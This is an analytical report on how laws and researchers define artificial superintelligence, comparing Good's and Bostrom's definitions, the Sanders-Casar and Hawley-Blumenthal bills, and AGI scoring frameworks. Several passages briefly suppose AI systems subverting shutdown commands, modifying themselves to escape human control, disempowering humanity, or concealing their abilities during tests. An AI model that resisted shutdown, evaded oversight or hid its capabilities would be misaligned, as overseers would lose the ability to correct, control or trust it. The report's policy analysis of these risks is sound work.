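# Defining superintelligence for regulation: breadth of capability, power to disempower, and why experts disagree

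## What superintelligence means and what a legal definition must do

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. The idea comes from philosophy and early speculation about computers, and most people use the term for a machine that nobody has built yet. Lawmakers in the United States and the United Kingdom have proposed banning its development, including the sponsors of the Sanders-Casar bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026.

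Lawmakers who want to ban superintelligence have to define it before anyone has built it, because once there is an example to examine, the ban has already failed. Lead in petrol was easier to ban because lawmakers could name the substance and a chemist could test a sample for it. A definition of superintelligence must also be clear enough for a company to tell, while a system is still in development, whether the finished product would be illegal.

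### From Good to Bostrom

Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, traces the idea of superintelligence to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do, and to the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

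Good used his definition as a premise in an argument. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all such activities could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. This loop is now called recursive self-improvement. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers takes Good's version as the basic argument that machine intelligence would increase explosively once it passed the human level.

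Good's definition is stricter than that argument requires, because it says "all." A machine that was better than every engineer at designing AI but worse than most people at charades would start the same loop, yet it would fall outside the definition. This hardly matters in a philosophical paper, but in a statute it would let a company escape the ban by leaving one skill out.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom loosened the wording. His paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, written before 2000, described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" across almost all fields, from science to social skills. His short piece on Edge, an online magazine, instead used "vastly outperforms" and "every significant cognitive domain". His best-known definition, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains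 of interest".

A more exact attempt came from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and his co-editors on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, grades performance within a single domain on a scale of five levels:

- subhuman: worse than most humans
- par-human: about as good as most humans
- weakly superhuman: better than all humans most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time
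- strongly superhuman: better than all humans by a significant margin
- optimal: as good as it is possible to be

A superintelligence is then a system that is strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. The definition includes "optimal" because a careful human can always force a draw at noughts and crosses, so no machine could be strongly superhuman at it. Without that clause, no machine could qualify as a superintelligence.

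| Definition | Measured against | Margin | Range of tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | "any man however clever" | "far surpass" | all intellectual activities |
| Bostrom, early paper | the best human brains | "much smarter" | practically every field |
| Edge piece | the best human brains | "vastly outperforms" | every significant cognitive domain |
| Bostrom's 2014 book | humans | "greatly exceeds" | virtually all domains of interest |
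| Yudkowsky | all humans | a significant margin, or optimal play | all cognitive domains |

All five describe roughly the same imagined machine, so a reader who only wants the idea can treat them as interchangeable, but a lawyer can't. In 2014 the comparator, the human or group the system is measured against, changes from the best human brains to "humans", which could mean an average adult, the leading expert in each field, or humanity working together. "Domains of interest" doesn't specify whose interest counts, and nobody has put a number on "greatly".

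### AGI and the chess program

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is one of two related ideas that are easy to confuse with superintelligence. It means AI that roughly equals human ability across most cognitive tasks. AGI would have the range of a superintelligence but not its margin over human ability.

The other is superhuman skill in one field, and chess is the standard case. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, an essay about the leading chess engine, notes that in November 2020 the program Komodo beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura after starting two pawns down. However decisively such a program wins, it isn't a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because it can't do other tasks, such as drafting a letter.

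The same essay gives a more troublesome example, a chess position in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them. A human player sees at once that the game is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White and corrects the evaluation only as the moves play out. So "better than humans at chess" is true of winning games, but not of every judgement a player makes along the way. This ambiguity arises even in chess, which is about as clearly defined as a domain can be. Anyone who writes "exceeds humans in a domain" into law will have to choose whether they mean results or individual judgements.

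The line between AGI and superintelligence is also unclear because companies draw it in different places. AGI, in OpenAI's charter, means "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". This definition requires systems to do better than humans, not just equal them, so OpenAI's AGI is already partway to superintelligence as the word is used here. The legal scholar Paul Weitzel argues in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 article in the Wayne Law Review, that by this test general AI arrived in the Victorian era, since machines had by then taken over most of the work that was economically valuable in 1700. The steel plough alone cut the time needed to till a field from 96 hours to eight.

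The joke is a little unfair, because a plough needs a ploughman and the definition includes "highly autonomous" to exclude such machines. Weitzel acknowledges this reply in a footnote. But the joke is partly right. Once machines do a job cheaply, people stop earning a living from it, so the work that counts as "most economically valuable work" changed between 1700 and 2026. A definition that uses the phrase therefore needs to specify a date.

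### What changes when the definition is law

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, distinguishes three reasons to define the technology: to build it, to study its effects, or to regulate it. Researchers can start with a rough definition of their goal and refine it as they work. A statutory definition is harder to write because it determines what the law covers and what powers the enforcing agency has.

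A legal definition of superintelligence must let developers determine whether it covers a planned system before they spend money building it. Where the penalty is criminal, American courts can strike down a law too vague to give fair notice. The definition must also be usable by people who disagree. A company's lawyers will press for the narrowest reading and the regulator may press for the widest, and neither has any reason to ask what Bostrom meant by the term. Finally, the definition must settle borderline cases, since those are the ones people go to court over.

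According to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a statutory definition can mark the limits of a word's ordinary meaning, extend it to things the word wouldn't normally cover, exclude things from it, or combine these. Where the statute doesn't settle what a word means, courts in many jurisdictions use the ordinary meaning, which may not be the one experts use. This is a risk with "superintelligence", which many people know mainly from films and headlines.

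In the United States, the wording of a statute now matters more. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook for legislative staff, cites the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Congress can now rely much less on courts to uphold an agency's interpretation of a loose term.

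Any wording that relies on what people regard as intelligent has a further problem, because people change their minds about it. In 1958 the computer scientist Allen Newell and his colleagues thought a successful chess machine would get to the core of human intellect. After one beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov called it as intelligent as an alarm clock. Weitzel also recounts an experiment by the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, who had some participants read about recent advances in AI and others read about trees, then asked everyone how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave more weight to the attributes that machines lack. A judge deciding whether a system's abilities are really "cognitive" could shift their view in the same way.

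### Catching too much and catching too little

A café owner puts up a "No dogs" sign to keep animals from bothering customers. The rule excludes a blind customer's sleeping guide dog, which would have bothered nobody. Lawyers call this over-inclusion, meaning that a rule covers something outside its aim. The rule also allows a screeching parrot, which is an example of under-inclusion because the rule misses something it was meant to stop.

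In Weitzel's examples from AI law, a definition that covers pocket calculators is over-inclusive. A law on abusive images that named generative adversarial networks, a common image-generation method in 2018, would be under-inclusive by 2024, when most image generators used diffusion instead. Weitzel doubts that any drafter can avoid both errors and suggests that legislators choose which they would rather make. He would prefer an over-inclusive definition for autonomous weapons, because a missed system could kill people, but an under-inclusive one for telemarketing, because the harm is a few unwanted calls and the compliance costs would fall on every small app developer.

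By that reasoning, supporters of a superintelligence ban should lean towards over-inclusion, since a missed system could cause the catastrophe they fear. But a ban that covered ordinary commercial models would close down research and products that few of its supporters say they want to stop.

Legal definitions that use exact numbers can fail too. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. As computers got faster, officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade, and the controls did less and less to keep computing power from American adversaries. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases like this, in which what the law specifies stops matching what lawmakers cared about.

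### What reviews of AI definitions found

There is no long record of superintelligence statutes to learn from, and the record for artificial intelligence isn't encouraging. Weitzel collected one hundred laws, strategies and agreements from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies, and coded the wording of each by hand. Thirty-two of them, including the Bletchley Declaration that governments issued at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, did not define AI, which left 68 definitions to study.

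The most common element was autonomy or decision-making, which appeared in 54 of the hundred documents. Learning or adapting appeared in 46, producing outputs in 42, and resemblance to humans in 36. Seventeen named particular technical designs. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he left circuitry out of his definition. A quarter of the jurisdictions used wording that, on Weitzel's reading, would cover a sundial or a dollar-store calculator.

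These figures describe one scholar's collection, which he assembled from news reports, tracking services and law-firm bulletins. He doesn't claim it is complete, and some of his readings are harsh. For example, he argues that the European Union's AI Act covers Microsoft Word and the video game Minecraft, because both are machine-based systems that work out from their inputs what output to produce. A court would probably read the Act more charitably, but a company deciding whether to launch a product can't count on that.

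Cavello and colleagues found that legal definitions of AI almost always come from one of four sources, and that drafters often copy a definition whole into laws with quite different goals. The oldest of the four, which is also the one later drafters most often adopt unchanged, comes from the 2018 act that set the American defence budget. It consists of five alternative definitions, one of which covers any artificial system "designed to think or act like a human". That breadth did little harm in the original act, because the Defense Department mainly wanted a shared vocabulary for planning and spending, but it becomes a serious problem when the same words are used in a prohibition.

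A definition of superintelligence would probably not have the same problem of covering calculators, since any test that demands performance far above the human level excludes them. Weitzel also has a stronger objection. He argues that to define powerful AI in advance, lawmakers would have to know which attributes, designs and methods make a system powerful, and that if anyone knew that, the systems would already exist. This seems right about definitions that describe how a machine works, but it is much weaker against definitions that describe what a machine can do. A government can offer a prize for a battery that holds a given charge without knowing how to make one, as long as it has a way to measure the charge.

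Weitzel also observes that policymakers want to regulate AI because it is powerful, and that likeness to humans is a poor stand-in for power. Proposals to ban superintelligence differ on much the same question and use two kinds of threshold.

A breadth threshold is a legal threshold based on the number of domains in which a system equals or beats humans. It is close to Good's and Bostrom's definitions, and whoever applies it must decide which domains count, which humans to compare the system with, and how large the margin has to be.

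A disempowerment threshold is a legal line based on whether a system could take away humans' control of their future. It directly targets the outcome that supporters of a ban fear, but an enforcer would have to judge, without letting the system try, whether it could cause that outcome.

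## How bills and treaty drafts define superintelligence

The Sanders-Casar bill uses both kinds of threshold. It would ban a system that exceeds people at most things, and also a system that could destroy or disempower humanity, even if it was bad at everything else. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493. Between those dates, they changed the definition in ways that affect which systems the ban would cover.

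### Three weeks of redrafting

When Sanders and Casar announced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill was still "forthcoming", and they published a short summary. The summary defined superintelligence as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over "a broad range of domains or tasks", including any system that "can easily be modified" to reach that level. A system would also qualify if it could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

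The press release from the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, uses a different test. It describes systems that "surpass human intelligence", could overthrow human governments, or have dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. A system that merely equalled people across a broad range of tasks would be illegal under the summary but not under the release. Press releases aren't statutes, and perhaps two staff members were writing for different readers, but anyone who followed the announcement could have come away with either version.

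The 23 September release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, uses "exceeds" instead of the summary's "match or exceed", and "most domains" instead of a broad range. The disempowerment part now covers a system able to "destroy or disempower humanity", and its example has narrowed to overthrowing the federal government. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes the same wording.

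The introduced bill is slightly different again. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it covers a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, which received the bill first, also uses "exceeds" and "plan and execute". So the sponsors kept the higher margin from the second release but returned to the first summary's "plan and execute". Neither account mentions the clause on easy modification or the example about overthrowing a government, but reporters often omit such qualifiers, so this is only weak evidence that the sponsors removed them.

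### What the changes do

Replacing "match or exceed" with "exceeds" matters most. AI that matches people across most tasks is AGI in the usual sense, so the summary's wording would have come close to banning AGI under the name of superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the summary's wording would have covered Astra.

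The newer wording excludes a system that only matches people. Its threshold is still much lower than Bostrom's "greatly exceeds", because the reported text has no adverb such as "greatly". A system that beat people by one percentage point in most domains would apparently count, so the bill's "artificial superintelligence" includes systems weaker than the term ordinarily implies.

"Most" is firmer than "a broad range". It normally means more than half, whereas a lawyer could argue that medicine, law and programming already make up a broad range. But whether a system passes the halfway mark can depend on whether domains or tasks are counted. Suppose a regulator lists ten domains containing a hundred tasks. A system exceeds people in six domains with five tasks each, and fails in the four that contain the other seventy tasks. It has beaten people in most domains but in only 30% of tasks. Since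 the phrase is "domains or tasks", a prosecutor could count whichever gave the higher share.

Without the clause on easy modification, a company could train a model that exceeds people at most things, add a filter that makes it refuse half of them, and argue that the product as built falls short of the threshold. If an engineer could remove the filter in an afternoon, the clause treats the model as though the filter weren't there. But the word "easily" leaves unclear who must be able to make the change. A change that is easy for the developer, who holds the model's files, may be impossible for a customer.

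"Plan and execute" requires both abilities in the same system. An automated launch system for nuclear weapons that fires whenever its sensors report an attack might kill most of humanity without planning anything. The phrase therefore doesn't cover it, although the wording in the release of 23 September, "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower", arguably does. An AI that could write a flawless plan for a coup but had no means of acting on it would also fall outside the definition. The case is less clear if the AI could persuade people to carry out the plan. Human coup leaders also rely on other people to do most of the work, and a court would probably accept that they executed their plans.

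Adding "destruction" to "disempowerment" probably changes little, since killing everybody also disempowers them. Removing "undermining" would change more, because people accuse leakers, satirists and foreign propagandists of undermining governments, and a chatbot that gave voters the wrong polling date might count as undermining one.

Even the shorter example is odd, because the word "including" makes overthrowing the U.S. government a way of disempowering humanity, although more than nine in ten people live outside the United States. If the example is in the bill, the bill's threshold for disempowerment is much lower than the phrase "disempowerment of humanity" suggests.

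### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Most of this wording is older than the Sanders-Casar bill. On 29 September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2938. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), artificial superintelligence is AI that exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit, all of these characteristics:

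- **Autonomy.** It can enable software or a device to work on its own, effectively and for long stretches, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
- **Breadth.** It can enable software or a device to match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, including decision-making, learning and adapting.
- **Self-modification.** It can enable software or a device to "potentially exhibit the capacity" to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly get round human control, posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity.

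The breadth condition is worded almost exactly like the Sanders-Casar summary of September 2026, including the phrase "performance and capabilities", and both texts cover systems that somebody could easily modify. The Sanders-Casar drafters most likely started from S. 2938 and made its breadth condition sufficient by itself. They seem to have moved self-modification elsewhere in the bill. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists it among the "superintelligence precursor characteristics", capabilities that the bill treats as signs of approaching superintelligence and restricts separately.

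Cavello and colleagues warned against copying a definition into a law with a different goal, and this looks like an example. S. 2938 would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy rather than ban superintelligence. A company's duty to take part would depend on how much computing power it used to train a model. The department would use the definition of superintelligence later, when advising Congress on whether the tested systems could reach that level and what the government might do about it, up to and including nationalisation. Misreading the definition would result in bad advice to Congress under S. 2938, but could contribute to a prison sentence under the Sanders-Casar bill.

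The definition in S. 2938 is also looser than its requirement to meet "all" conditions implies, because the self-modification condition is hedged. The AI need only "potentially" have the capacity to modify itself, and the danger need only be plausible. A coding model with access to its own training scripts might satisfy that condition even if it had never changed them.

The bill's definition of ordinary AI is another problem. To be artificial superintelligence under S. 2938, a system must first be "artificial intelligence", which the bill defines as technology that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Read literally, this could exclude the system that people most fear, one that pursues objectives no human chose. A court would probably reply that the developers gave the system some objective in training, and the bill elsewhere plainly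 refers to AI that pursues goals its designers didn't intend.

S. 2938 has no disempowerment condition like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill. Its closest equivalent is the language about getting around human control.

| Text | Date | Comparator | Margin | Breadth | Disempowerment clause | Conditions joined by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S. 2938, U.S. Senate text | 29 September 2025 | human performance | match or exceed | most domains or tasks | none; nearest is getting round human control | and |
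| Sanders and Casar, summary | 3 September 2026 | human performance | match or exceed | broad range of domains or tasks | plan and execute disempowerment, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | or |
| Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, release | 3 September 2026 | human intelligence | surpass | not stated | capacity to overthrow human governments | or |
| Release reprinted by the Orlando Advocate | 23 September 2026 | human performance | exceed | most domains | destroy or disempower, including by overthrowing the federal government | or |
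| S. 5493, as Stan and the Los Angeles Times describe it | 23 September 2026 | human performance | exceed | most domains or tasks | plan and execute destruction or disempowerment | or |

Like Bostrom's 2014 book, all five texts refer to human performance or intelligence without specifying which humans. A system could exceed a typical adult in most domains years before it exceeded the best specialist in each, so two people could disagree about whether it was legal under the same definition.

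### "And" and "or"

When a law joins its conditions with "or", it covers any system that meets at least one of them, so adding a condition can only widen the definition. If the conditions are joined with "and", a system must meet all of them, and adding another can only narrow the definition.

S. 5493 bans an office assistant that beats people at most cognitive tasks, even if it acts only when asked and can't alter itself, because breadth alone is enough. S. 2938 doesn't classify the same assistant as superintelligence, because it has neither autonomy nor the ability to modify itself.

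Suppose a system can design a lethal virus, order the materials and arrange the release, but can't do anything else. S. 5493 would ban it if it could plan and execute the destruction of humanity. S. 2938 wouldn't count it as superintelligence, however dangerous it was, because its abilities are too narrow. That bill would still allow the government to test the system if its developer had used enough computing power, but a specialised model might not need that much.

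S. 5493 does not cover everything that S. 2938 does. An AI could equal people across most tasks without exceeding them, work alone for months and rewrite its own code in ways that could plausibly escape oversight. It would qualify as superintelligence under S. 2938, because matching people is enough. Under S. 5493, it would fail the breadth condition, so it would count only if it could destroy or disempower humanity. The summary of 3 September would have covered it, so this gap appeared when the sponsors dropped "match".

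Whether a definition joins its conditions with "or" or "and" also affects how much harm a bad test does. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each test misses a system with the relevant ability 20% of the time and wrongly flags a system without it 10% of the time, with independent errors. An "or" definition with two conditions would catch a system with both abilities 96% of the time, since the system escapes only if both tests miss it (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). An "and" definition with three conditions would catch a system with all three abilities only about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). But the "or" definition would wrongly flag a system with none of the abilities 19% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the "and" definition.

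Real errors wouldn't be independent. A model that concealed its abilities in one test might well conceal them in the next, in which case further tests would add less protection than these figures suggest. But the general trade-off would remain. People who think one missed superintelligence could end human civilisation will accept many false alarms and choose "or", while those who think the main danger is a ban on useful software will prefer "and".

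A definition that joins two conditions with "or" would be easier to prosecute under than one that joins them with "and", because the prosecutor could prove whichever condition was easier. Under an "and" definition, the developer would need to defeat only one condition. The developer could also plan for this by building a system that met every condition but one, much as a company could escape Good's definition by leaving out a single skill.

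A system able to outwit humanity and take control would probably also exceed people in most domains, so the breadth condition in S. 5493 would usually cover it already. The disempowerment condition then mainly adds narrow but lethal systems like the virus designer. Most of the ban's reach therefore comes from the breadth condition, although the sponsors argue for the ban mainly on grounds of control. In the announcement released by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Casar called for an immediate ban on "AI systems too powerful to control".

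The breadth condition bans a system that beats people at most tasks even if it does as it is told. Supporters can defend this by arguing that nobody would know such a system was obedient until it was too late, and that breadth is more practical to measure than the power to overthrow humanity. Opponents can answer that the ban would cover systems that don't do what it is meant to prevent. Sponsors who cared only about control could replace "or" with "and", so that the ban covered only systems that both exceed people broadly and could disempower them. But the ban would then miss a narrow system that designs viruses, and prosecutors would always have to prove that a system could disempower people, which is the harder condition to prove.

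### Where the proposals stand

Neither American bill is close to becoming law. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the Sanders-Casar bill remained in committee after its introduction in September 2026. The Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but not everyone who wants action on superintelligence supports this ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit for taking the subject seriously, but that he preferred "a more measured approach".

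S. 2938 has support from both parties but was still in committee in March 2026. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on that committee, became a cosponsor in March. The author thought her position might be enough to get the bill considered, though industry opposition could still stop it.

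Both bills will lapse if they haven't passed when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, and could change the wording. Parts of S. 2938 may also survive in other legislation. Sen. Blackburn's office has outlined a much wider bill that includes protections for children online and, like S. 2938, an "Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program" in the Department of Energy.

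Outside Congress, the British MP Alex Sobel has proposed a bill, which the campaign group ControlAI supports, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, have drafted an international agreement. The Sanders-Casar bill would direct the United States to seek agreements against superintelligence. Countries could sign such an agreement and still disagree about what it covers. If one country applied the definition in S. 5493 and another applied the definition in S. 2938, a laboratory in the second country could lawfully build the office assistant that the first had agreed to destroy.

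President Trump has made "superintelligence" harder to use without a definition. In the week the bill was introduced, he told the United Nations that US government documents would now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake, Common Dreams reported. That usage covers all AI, including spam filters. It wouldn't affect S. 5493, which has its own definition. But if a later law or treaty banned "superintelligence" without defining it, readers would have to work out whether the drafters meant Bostrom's concept or AI in general.

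## Breadth of capability as the threshold

Testing whether a system "exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains" requires deciding which humans to compare it with, which domains to count, how far it must outscore those humans, and in what share of the domains. In the wording that reporters attribute to S. 5493, "exceeds" means by any margin and "most" means more than half. The wording doesn't specify which humans or domains to use, and those choices can change whether the same system meets the definition.

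### The four choices

Most adults can't read a brain scan or draft a patent, so a system needs very little skill to beat the median adult at either. Professionals are a better comparison for that kind of work, but no profession corresponds to comforting a friend or noticing sarcasm. The best individual is hard to beat and also hard to test, because a regulator would have to find that person and persuade them to take part. Comparing a system with humanity as a whole is harder still, because humanity's score in physics would be something like what all physicists could achieve together if they dropped everything else, and nobody can run that experiment.

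"Human performance" could also mean the performance of one person across every domain or of a different person in each. The median lawyer, doctor and programmer are three different people, and few lawyers can do the other two jobs. A system that matches all three has a wider range of skills than almost any individual, even though it outperforms none of the three.

With s for the system's score in a domain and c for the comparator's, a breadth threshold is a rule of this form:

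*A system passes if s ≥ (1 + d) × c in at least a share b of the listed domains.*

Here d is the margin and b is the share. "Match or exceed" sets d at zero, "exceed" at any positive number, and "greatly exceed" at some larger number. "Most" puts b just above one half. "Virtually all" might mean 0.9 or 0.95. "A broad range" gives no proportion, so b could be 0.3 if the three domains out of ten differed enough from one another.

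The rule works only if scores in different domains are comparable, so that "20% better" means the same thing in law as in chess. They rarely are. Suppose the median professional answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly and the system answers 99. The system gives 10% more right answers and makes 90% fewer mistakes. If the law required a 50% margin, the system would pass if regulators measured mistakes but fail if they measured right answers. No system could pass on right answers, since it would need 135 out of 100.

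Chess ratings pose a different problem because they have no natural zero. A program rated 3,600 has a rating 29% higher than that of a champion rated 2,800. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change how the games go, but it would shrink the program's lead to 21%.

Percentiles solve part of this problem. A system at the 99th percentile in both law and chess outperforms 99 people in 100 at each, whatever units the original tests used. But once a system beats everyone, its percentile can't show by how much, which matters because definitions of superintelligence describe a system that "greatly exceeds" the best human.

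The rule also gives strange results where humans can't do the task at all. If echolocation were one of the domains, for example, c would be zero, so (1 + d) × c would also be zero and any score would pass at any margin.

### An invented system in ten domains

A hypothetical system beats the median adult in nine of ten domains, the median professional in seven and the best human in three. The table shows which wordings of the threshold it meets, counting "virtually all" as at least nine in ten and ignoring any requirement that the margin be large.

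| Comparator | Domains beaten | "A broad range" | "Most" | "Virtually all" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median adult | 9 of 10 | yes | yes | yes, barely |
| Median professional | 7 of 10 | yes | yes | no |
| Best human | 3 of 10 | arguable | no | no |

Under the breadth condition of S. 5493, this system is illegal if "human" means a typical adult or a typical professional, but legal if it means the best person in each field. Under Bostrom's 2014 wording, it might count as a superintelligence if "humans" means median adults and its margins over them are large. That would be odd, because the best humans still beat it at seven things out of ten.

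Now suppose that mathematics is one of the three domains in which the system beats the best human, and that a regulator replaces "mathematics" with algebra, geometry, number theory, probability, calculus and logic. The system beats the best human in all six. It now wins in eight of fifteen domains instead of three of ten. That is 53%, which counts as "most", although the system itself hasn't changed.

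The regulator could be acting in good faith, since most mathematicians would think six fields a reasonable way to divide the subject. The developer can also argue for dividing domains. The system does better than the median professional in seven domains and worse in three. If the developer's lawyer persuades a court to divide one of those three into six, and the system does worse in all six, it will be better in only seven of fifteen domains, or 47%, which is below the threshold.

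Fixed weights would stop this. If mathematics carries a tenth of the total weight, each of its six parts carries a sixtieth, and the system's share against the best human stays at three tenths however finely anyone divides the subject. But someone would have to choose the weights, and the bill's reported wording provides neither a list nor weights.

### Levels of AGI

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a way to measure breadth. It rates systems on performance, meaning how well they do a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks they do that well. For most levels, systems are compared with a sample of adults who already have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

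| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow systems at that level in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 |
| Virtuoso | 99th percentile | the game-playing programs Deep Blue and AlphaGo |
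| Superhuman | outperforms all humans | Stockfish, the protein-structure program AlphaFold |

Morris and colleagues define an artificial superintelligence as a general system that reaches the "Superhuman" level on their scale. As of September 2023, they rated general chatbots such as ChatGPT only as "Emerging AGI", because the chatbots were competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most other tasks. They proposed no benchmark, so these ratings were estimates.

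The framework fixes the comparator for each level and sets the margin at zero or just above it, but it doesn't specify the tasks. Morris and colleagues argue that nobody could list everything a general intelligence can do, and they want a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding tasks to. That is sensible for research, but if a ban relied on such a benchmark, a developer's system could become illegal because someone had added tasks to the test.

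The required share of tasks is also unsettled. The framework defines each level by performance on "most" tasks, but its authors decline to name a percentage and expect it to be "very high", though probably short of 100%. If lawmakers borrowed the levels and kept the word "most", the threshold would be much lower than the authors intended.

Comparing systems only with skilled adults brings back the problem of comparing domains. Hundreds of millions of people can write an English essay, and the median writer among them is unremarkable. The median neurosurgeon has trained for well over a decade. Reaching the 50th percentile in neurosurgery is much harder than reaching it in essay writing, but each counts as one task at the "Competent" level.

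In his newsletter, Import AI (2023), Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic suggested simply referring people who needed to define AGI for policy to the framework, because its human baseline is measurable. He was right that a percentile is easier to check than a phrase like "human-level". But a legislature that adopted the framework would still have most of the work left to do, because it would have to write the list of tasks.

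According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised it for classing every system as either narrow or general. Their own scheme, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has five levels of generality. A graded scale describes systems better, and it would show a regulator how close a system was to the threshold. The regulator would still need a threshold, because a ban has to treat every system as either covered or not covered.

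### Testing a machine like a person

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplied the list of abilities that the DeepMind framework lacked. It defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Most major intelligence tests for people use the same classification.

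The list has ten domains, each worth 10% of the total and divided into narrower abilities with their own fixed weights. Testers give the system tasks like those psychologists give people. For example, they test reasoning by asking for a travel plan that satisfies several constraints, and long-term memory by asking about something the user mentioned the day before. A system that can do everything on the list scores 100%, which counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) scored as follows.

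| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

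These scores are a year old and models have changed since, so they are more useful for illustrating the method than for judging today's systems. The total of 57% suggests that GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI, but under the rule set out above, it matched the comparator in only two of the ten domains (mathematics, and reading and writing). Both descriptions are accurate, but a statute that covers systems matching humans in "most domains" would depend on the number of domains matched, and GPT-5 would fall well short.

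The total also depends on how the domains are weighted. Three of the ten domains concern memory, where GPT-5 was weak. Merging those three into one and weighting the resulting eight domains equally would raise GPT-5's total to about 65%. This is the splitting problem again, in a real and carefully made list. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and recommend reporting all the domain scores alongside the total.

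The scale can't identify a superintelligence either, because it stops at 100%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics, and a system that was far better than every living mathematician would get the same score. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Bostrom's definition of superintelligence in a list of related concepts but don't offer a way to score it.

### Whether strengths should make up for weaknesses

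A total also lets strong domains make up for weak ones. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this inflates the result, because a mind with no lasting memory isn't general however good it is at calculus. The proposed remedy is a family of averages that penalise unevenness to different degrees. For n domain scores s₁ to sₙ, each average is

M = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

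and a lower value of p punishes weak scores more. Take a system that scores 100% in one domain and 25% in another. With p = 1, M is the ordinary average, 62.5%. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, 50%, and with p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, 40%.

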